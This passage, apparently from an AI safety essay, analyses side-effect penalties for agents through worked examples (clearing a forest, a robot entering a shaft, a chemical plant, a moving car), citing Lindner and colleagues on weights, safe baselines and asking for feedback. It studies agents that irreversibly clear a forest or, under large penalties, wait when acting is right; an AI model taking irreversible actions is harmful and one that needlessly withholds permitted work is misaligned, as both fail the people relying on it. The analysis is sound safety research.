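Suppose a broken instrument convinces the well-informed agent that the chance of finding the plant is 0.1 when it is really 0.5. Without a penalty, the agent clears the forest. With a payment in every period and β = 0.2, it waits and earns 1.3 on average instead of 1.2.

Good evidence doesn't weaken the penalty either. If the instrument works and has ruled out the plant, the agent still waits and loses 0.1. A fixed penalty can keep bad evidence from persuading the agent only by keeping good evidence from persuading it too. A smaller β, such as 0.07, lets some evidence change the agent's decision, but the broken instrument could then mislead the agent by reporting an even lower probability.

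#### Its errors lean towards inaction

A penalty that is too large usually makes an agent do too little, and designers can correct this later if doing nothing was safe. In the forest example, a very high β keeps the reckless agent from ever clearing the forest. If there is a 10% chance of the plant, the resulting loss is 0.42 over the two periods. If the designers notice after the first period and remove the penalty, the loss is only 0.06, whereas they couldn't restore a forest that the agent had cleared.

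This advantage disappears when inaction is dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car. Lindner and colleagues add that if the agent takes over a car that is already moving, even inaction from the start is an unsafe baseline.

A version of the forest example shows that a penalty can cause harm even when the agent has no false beliefs. Suppose the plant is there with probability 0.5 and a standing forest has a real 30% chance of burning down in the first period. Waiting is then worth 0.91 and clearing now is worth 1.2, so a well-informed agent should clear. The penalty doesn't count the loss of a forest that would have burned anyway, but with β = 0.3 it still reduces the value of clearing to 1.2 − 0.42 = 0.78 and the value of waiting to 0.91 − 0.105 = 0.805. The agent therefore waits and loses 0.29 on average, although the same β would have corrected the reckless agent in a forest without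 fires.

#### It can learn its weights from people

People can replace the equal weights with better ones. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent asks an overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. They also describe Shah and colleagues' idea that the world's present state contains information about what people want, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it. Even a crude penalty on change can use this information, which may be missing from the task reward.

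A penalty that uses no information about value can favour the wrong outcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

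Learning what people value can also fail if the agent starts from the same bad prior. A prior can favour a world in which people say they want the vase intact but really want it broken, and no answer they give counts as evidence against that hypothesis. The weights also contain no information about whether an action will destroy something, so an agent may know exactly how much people value the vase and still believe that it can't break.

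### What a penalty needs in order to add information

In the robot examples, suppose the designers calculate the penalty from their own map of the building instead of from the robot's beliefs, and the map shows that the shaft has no exit. The robot then loses β at every step in the shaft, whether or not it believes there is a ladder. No reward exceeds 1, so entering is worth at most 1 − β. A robot that earns 0.8 by cleaning will therefore stay out if β is above 0.2, however strongly its prior favours heaven.

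Showing the robot the map would not have corrected its prior, because that prior gives equal probability to seeing the map in both worlds, as it does for the warning sign on the hatch. The penalty avoids this problem by changing the robot's reward instead of its beliefs. The map also shows that the dogmatic robot could clean the floor and come back, so the penalty would no longer apply to cleaning. But with ε = 0.1, that robot would still value cleaning at no more than about 0.09, because it would still expect hell. To correct that belief, it needs to see what happens when a mentor cleans.

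The map has to be right about actions nobody has tried, and it covers only the dangers the designers know about or can infer. An error in the map can make the agent reckless or timid, just as an error in the prior can. The map's advantage is that the designers can check it against surveys, engineering tests and other agents' accidents without overcoming the agent's false beliefs.

The weight needs a justification of the same kind. In the forest, it depended on a 37.5% chance that the agent underestimated the plant, or an 18% chance that the reward left out something like the water, which are the break-even points given the losses on each side. A designer who picks β because the agent behaves well in a test has no such estimate for the next forest.

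The baseline must be a policy that is safe in the current situation. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over instead of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues say experts can sometimes design such a policy, but doing so takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that require continuous control as an open problem.

They also suggest that a large penalty could prompt the agent to ask for feedback instead of just reducing its reward. A reckless agent would then have to ask before clearing the forest, and the villagers could mention their water. Their answer would give the agent information that was in neither the prior nor the penalty. But if a dogmatic prior keeps an agent inactive, it would not ask, because it plans no action with a large penalty.
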